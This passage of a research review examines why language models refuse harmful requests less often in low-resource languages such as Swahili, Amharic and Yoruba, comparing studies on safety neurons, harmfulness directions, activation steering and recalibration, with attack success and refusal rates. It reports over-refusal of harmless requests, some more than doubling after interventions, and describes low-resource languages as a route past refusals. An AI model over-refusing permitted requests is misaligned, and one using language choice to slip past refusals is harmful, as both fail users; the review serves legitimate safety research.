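The kernel reduced attack success slightly more than the English set, by 0.8 points in Qwen3 and 1.5 in Llama 3.1. The difference in Qwen3 is small enough to be chance. The union did better than the kernel in both models, so neurons don't have to be common to all six languages to be useful for training. The kernel's clearest advantage over the English set was in mathematics, where Qwen3 scored 13 points higher. Xie and colleagues don't report results for training random neurons, a control that accounted for much of the improvement in the ICML study.

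*Safety Kernel* compares the kernel with the ICML method from *Who Transfers Safety?*, but the older method's scores differ between the two papers. In *Who Transfers Safety?*, the average attack success rate against Llama 3.1 with the older method was 0.29% on AdvBench-x and 3.41% on MultiJail. *Safety Kernel* reports 1.11% and 4.41% for the same method, mostly because the Bengali figures are higher, and gives no reason for the change. The kernel's own rates are 1.20% and 4.35%, about the same as the older method's new scores but worse than its original ones. On Gemma 2, where the older method's averages are unchanged, the kernel did better on both tests.

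The improvement also reached languages outside the six. On German, Japanese, Javanese, Russian and Vietnamese translations of MultiJail, average attack success fell from 14.4% to 9.0% in Qwen3 and from 18.7% to 4.8% in Llama 3.1. In Javanese, which has the least text of the five, it fell from 14.9% to 5.1% in Llama 3.1, about as low as in the others. In Qwen3 it fell only from 15.2% to 11.1%, the highest final rate of the five.

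## Harmful requests that are recognised but not refused

Zhang and colleagues attribute unsafe answers in languages such as Bengali to a shortage of safety neurons. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) argue instead that models often represent harmful requests in low-resource languages as harmful, but that the internal signal is too weak to trigger a refusal.

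Refusing a harmful request takes two steps. The model must first recognise the harm, which here means only that its activations differ between harmful and harmless requests. Later computation must then turn that difference into a refusal. If a model answers a harmful request in Khmer, we can't tell from the answer alone which step failed. The two steps do seem to be distinct. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found that in GPT-OSS, an openly available OpenAI model, the direction for harmfulness is nearly perpendicular to the direction for refusal (cosine 0.16).

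An earlier explanation was that the failure occurs in the first step. Wang and colleagues, who found that refusal directions transfer between languages in which a model reliably refuses, attributed unsafe answers to poor separation of harmful and harmless requests outside English. They measured separation with the silhouette score, which is near 1 for tight, distant clusters and near 0 for overlapping ones. In Llama 3.1, the score was 0.50 for English and 0.22 for German. But the score is a poor guide to which languages are safe, because it was higher for Yoruba (0.32) than for German, although the model fulfilled 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and only 3.5% in German. Wang and colleagues attributed Yoruba's score to an unusually compact cluster of harmful requests.

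A model that can't recognise harmful requests in Khmer needs more data to understand the language better, but a small adjustment might be enough for one that recognises them and still doesn't refuse.

### A harmfulness score in 23 languages

Aziz and colleagues tested the chat versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B on requests machine-translated from English. They grouped languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. Ten languages were high-resource and seven were medium-resource. The six low-resource languages, each with less than 0.1% of the pages, were Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba.

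On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in the high-resource languages, 78.9% in the medium-resource ones and 43.9% in the low-resource ones. They refused 9.9% of harmless requests in the low-resource languages.

To measure recognition, the researchers took the model's internal vector $h(x)$ at the last token of each request $x$, in one middle layer. They averaged these vectors over harmful requests in the ten high-resource languages ($\mu_H$) and over harmless ones ($\mu_N$). The difference gives a harmfulness direction $v$, and each request's score is its position along that direction:

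$$v = \frac{\mu_H - \mu_N}{\lVert \mu_H - \mu_N \rVert}, \qquad s(x) = h(x) \cdot v$$

They measured how well the score separated harmful from harmless requests in each language using the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The AUC is 0.5 if the score is uninformative and 1 if every harmful request scores higher than every harmless one.

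A high AUC doesn't guarantee refusals. Suppose harmful requests in English score between 8 and 10, harmless ones score between 2 and 4, and the model refuses any request above 6. If harmful requests in Swahili score between 4 and 5 and harmless ones between 0 and 2, the AUC is 1 in both languages, but the model refuses none of the harmful requests in Swahili.

The AUC was above 0.85 in most languages and far above 0.5 in all of them, including several in which the model refused less than a quarter of harmful requests. Harmful requests in low-resource languages also tended to score lower than those in high-resource languages. Adding the harmfulness direction to the model's activations increased refusals in many low-resource settings, but a larger addition was needed than in high-resource languages.

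### Recalibrating the step to refusal

If the scores are informative but too low, one remedy is to reuse the signal from high-resource languages and change the threshold for refusal. Aziz and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's activations in high-resource languages, then adjusted its threshold using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language. If the classifier labels a request as harmful, the method strengthens the harmfulness signal while the model responds. Otherwise, it removes the signal. The method doesn't change the model's weights.

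These are the shares of requests refused, in per cent, averaged over the six low-resource languages:

| Requests and model | Before | High-resource data only | With 32 examples of each kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, Gemma 2 | 70.3 | 84.3 | 90.8 |
| Harmful, Qwen2.5 | 28.8 | 55.1 | 62.7 |
| Harmful, Llama 3.1 | 32.5 | 24.3 | 48.0 |
| Harmless, Gemma 2 | 10.1 | 8.7 | 11.3 |
| Harmless, Qwen2.5 | 13.5 | 16.4 | 20.2 |
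| Harmless, Llama 3.1 | 5.9 | 5.2 | 6.5 |

Across the three models, refusals of harmful requests rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, closing about half the gap to the high-resource languages. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 9.9% to 12.7%. The method was fairly selective, much more so than AdaSteer, an existing method that led to refusals of 52.8% of harmless requests when given the same data.

Some results were worse than the averages. In Sinhala, Qwen's refusals of harmless requests more than doubled, from 11.6% to 25.6%. In Yoruba, Qwen already refused 39.8% of harmless requests before the intervention, almost as many as harmful ones (43.5%). Llama became less safe when the classifier used only high-resource data, so a signal learned from high-resource languages isn't always usable without examples in the target language.

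Aziz and colleagues also report that the method preserves the models' general abilities, because accuracy on a multiple-choice knowledge test hardly changed in four of the languages. This is weak evidence because Qwen scored only 26% to 28% before the intervention, on a test where guessing gives 25%, so its score had little room to fall.

The harmful requests that the models still didn't refuse show that calibration is only part of the problem. In Gemma, the classifier had wrongly labelled 94% of these requests as harmless. In Qwen, it had correctly labelled 68% of them as harmful and the method had strengthened the signal, but the model still didn't refuse. Llama's failures were split evenly between these two kinds.

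The method also worked on IndoSafety, a set of harmful requests that native speakers wrote or edited in five varieties of Indonesian and related regional languages. The refusal rate rose from 6.0% to 68.1% in Qwen, from 14.9% to 88.7% in Gemma and from 16.2% to 60.4% in Llama. Intervening on every request, whatever the classifier's label, raised the rate by only another two to four percentage points. But IndoSafety has no matching harmless requests, so these results don't show whether the method was selective.

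*Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* similarly describes the refusal mechanism as present but not activated in Yoruba, Igbo, Igala and Hausa. It tries to activate the mechanism with a direction computed from English requests.

### Harmless requests that sound harmful

The evidence that a model recognises harmful requests depends on the harmless requests used for comparison. Aziz and colleagues took their harmless requests from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. These differ from the harmful requests in topic, vocabulary and length, so a model could separate the two groups without recognising harm.

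In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) tested this in Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B. They trained a classifier on English activations to separate harmful from harmless requests, then applied it to nine other languages. In the easy test, the harmless requests came from Alpaca. In the hard test, both the harmful and harmless requests came from XSTest, whose harmless requests resemble harmful ones in wording. For example, a question about how to kill a computer process contains a violent verb but is harmless. A classifier given only the length of each request had an AUC of 0.69 in the easy test and 0.53 in the hard one.

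These are some of the AUCs for the classifier trained on English activations:

| Language | Easy test, Qwen | Hard test, Qwen | Hard test, Aya |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.995 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.547 |

The easy test reproduces the result of Aziz and colleagues, even for Amharic. In the hard test, performance in Amharic falls almost to chance, while performance in English and French barely changes. Balani and Panda conclude that the representation of harm itself is worse in languages with fewer resources.

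Poor translation could produce the same pattern, so the requests were translated back into English and their overlap with the originals was measured. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese had nearly equal overlap, but the AUC fell by 0.21 in Telugu and by only 0.04 in Arabic and 0.02 in Vietnamese. Translation quality is therefore unlikely to explain the whole drop. It remains a possible explanation because a harmful XSTest request may differ from its harmless counterpart by a single word, and a translation that gets that word wrong may still overlap heavily with the original.

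The number of tokens per word explains about half of the effect of resource level. The remaining effect was no longer statistically significant, but nine languages are too few to tell whether it is real. The hard test changed the harmful requests as well as the harmless ones, so part of the drop may occur because its harmful requests are subtler in any language.

The main limitation is that the classifier was trained only on English. If a model encodes harm in Swahili along a different direction, an English classifier will miss it. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) rewrote each of 385 harmful requests as a harmless one with the same structure and length, translated the pairs into 17 languages, and trained a separate classifier for each language in Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Aya.

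The AUC was at least 0.85 for all but the lowest-resource group of languages. It was this high even for Swahili, where the English classifier had done poorly. For Yoruba and Zulu, it approached 0.5 in the late layers. Replacing the harmful phrase changes the vocabulary as well as the intent, so these classifiers may have learned to detect dangerous words instead of intent. Still, the results suggest that the models encode something about harm in Swahili, in a different form from English, and much less in Yoruba and Zulu.

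Ifebi and colleagues also classified the failures as weak recognition, a weak link to refusal, or both. Most involved both, a few in the lowest-resource languages involved only weak recognition, and none involved only a weak link. These results contradict the claim in the June paper's title, at least as a general rule.

### Literal and localised requests in four African languages

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) tested Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B on harmful questions in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected machine translations of the questions, then wrote a second version of each in more natural, locally grounded language. The researchers gave the models both versions.

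Their main result is that the African languages retain less than 10% of the English refusal signal in nearly every combination of language and model. This is not a rate of refusals. It describes activations at layer 16. If $r_{en}$ is the difference between the average vectors for harmful and harmless requests in English, and $r_k$ is the same difference in language $k$, the retained share is

$$R_k = \frac{r_{en} \cdot r_k}{r_{en} \cdot r_{en}} \times 100\%$$

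For literal translations, the share was 27.3% for Swahili in Llama and below 10% in the other 11 cases, including six where it was negative. A negative share means that harmful requests lie further from the English "harmful" side than harmless ones do. Localised wording made little difference, with a share of 27.7% for Swahili in Llama and less than 7% in every other case.

Oppong and colleagues conclude that the models encode harmful concepts but don't route them to the refusal mechanism. This would agree with Aziz and colleagues, but the measure Oppong and colleagues use can't show it, because it can be equally low whether the model separates harmful from harmless requests well or hardly at all. Suppose the difference between the two kinds of request is (2, 0) in English. If it is (0.1, 3) in Hausa, the retained share is 5%, although the requests are further apart than in English. If it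 is (0.1, 0) in Hausa, the share is also 5%, but the model hardly separates them.

The researchers support their reading by noting that literal and localised requests produce nearly identical differences within each language, with cosines from 0.95 to 0.996. But the two results would be close whether or not the model detected any harm, because both versions ask the same questions and the researchers subtracted the same harmless average from each.

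Another problem is that the harmless requests in the African languages weren't translations of the English ones. The English requests came from a set of safety prompts, the Twi ones from a parallel text collection, and the others from collections of instructions. Each difference between harmful and harmless requests therefore also reflects the style of the collection, and a low retained share may partly be due to mismatched styles.

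This may explain a direct conflict with the June study. Both groups tested Qwen2.5-7B on Swahili and Amharic at adjacent layers (15 and 16). Aziz and colleagues found that harmful requests usually score higher than harmless ones, while Oppong and colleagues found small negative shares for literal translations. Aziz and colleagues translated the same harmless requests into every language, which makes their comparison cleaner on this point.

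Measuring a single layer can also miss a signal. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, studied Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik in a larger Qwen2.5 model. At layer 30, where Ivanova extracted the English refusal signal, the Bashkir signal was nearly at right angles to the English one. The Bashkir signal was most like the English one around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik signal around layers 20 to 25. Adding the English signal reduced the share of harmful requests the model fulfilled from 24.7% to about 1% in Belarusian, but only from 87.9% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92.0% to 43% in Tajik. Ivanova doesn't report how this affected responses to harmless requests.

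As a behavioural check, Oppong and colleagues calculated the probability that a model would produce one of a few standard refusal phrases. This probability averaged about 1%, which greatly understates how often models refuse because it misses refusals worded differently. For Swahili it was about 0.2%, whereas Aziz and colleagues found that Llama refused 38.6% of harmful requests in Swahili.

Reading the models' answers is more informative, but it also provides only weak evidence of recognition. In the paper's main example, Mistral agrees to help with a harmful request in Swahili. The text presents the answer as coherent Swahili that proves the model understood, but according to the note beside it, the model had limited understanding of the request.

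A third possibility is that the model can't write a refusal. The native speakers noted severe corruption of the Amharic script in Qwen2.5's answers. Qwen2.5 refused only 4.4% of harmful Amharic requests in the June study, but Aziz and colleagues told their automatic judge to count garbled or irrelevant answers as non-refusals. Some of the model's apparent failures to refuse in Amharic, including some that remained after the intervention, may therefore be nonsense rather than harmful help.

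### Refusal features that change their meaning

All these studies assume that a signal for harm or refusal in English means the same thing in other languages. A small, informal study posted on a web forum questions this assumption for sparse autoencoder features. It used Gemma-2-2B and 200 pairs of harmful requests, which another model translated into Japanese, Dutch and Spanish. For each feature, the study tested whether stronger activation correlated with more refusals.

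Dozens of features predicted refusal in English. In the other languages, most of them predicted it less well or not at all, and some predicted the opposite. One feature had a coefficient of +0.98 in English and −0.79 in Japanese, so stronger activation predicted refusal in English and an answer in Japanese.

The post lists several limits. It covers one layer of a very small model, nobody checked the translations, and none of the languages is low-resource. The statistics are a bigger concern, because the autoencoder has about 16,000 features and testing that many at the usual 5% level would produce up to 800 false positives. Features that pass by chance in English will naturally fail in Japanese, even if no feature changes its meaning. The study also judged only the first 30 tokens of each answer, which could miss a refusal that follows a polite opening. It tested correlations but didn't switch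 any features on or off.

A shared refusal direction could survive even if some features change meaning between languages, because it combines many features whose contributions can shift without changing the overall effect. Such changes would be a bigger problem for methods that select single units in English and rely on each one having the same function in other languages.

### Results that would separate the explanations

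The three explanations make different predictions about the same model and language:

- If recognition is weak, the model's activations won't separate harmful requests from harmless ones with similar wording, even for a classifier trained in that language. Strengthening the refusal signal will then raise refusals of both kinds about equally.
- If the link to refusal is weak, a classifier will separate the two kinds well. Recalibration will raise refusals of harmful requests and leave the similar harmless ones mostly alone.
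- If shared safety neurons are missing, languages with fewer of them will be less safe, and training those neurons will help more than training others that are equally influential.

No study has tested the first two predictions together. Aziz and colleagues intervened but used harmless requests that are easy to tell apart from harmful ones, while Balani and Panda used difficult ones but didn't intervene. Applying the June method to pairs of harmful and harmless requests, written by native speakers of a language such as Swahili, would decide between the two explanations. Suppose it raised refusals of harmful requests from 40% to 80%. If refusals of their harmless counterparts rose from 5% to 10%, the weak link would be the better explanation. If they rose from 5% to 45%, the model would only have become more cautious, as weak recognition predicts. Native speakers would also have to mark garbled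 answers separately.

The answer may differ between languages and models. Most of these studies used open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) tested three commercial models, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and found no simple drop in safety from English to Hausa.

The explanation based on missing neurons may overlap with the other two, because safety neurons could help the model recognise harm or turn that recognition into a refusal. Zhang and colleagues showed that switching off the shared safety neurons reduces refusals in other languages, but they didn't measure recognition. An experimenter could switch off the safety neurons that Bengali shares with English and then compute the harmfulness scores of Bengali requests in a later layer. If refusals fell but the scores still separated harmful from harmless requests, the neurons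 would be part of the link between recognition and refusal. If the separation disappeared too, the model would need them to recognise harm.
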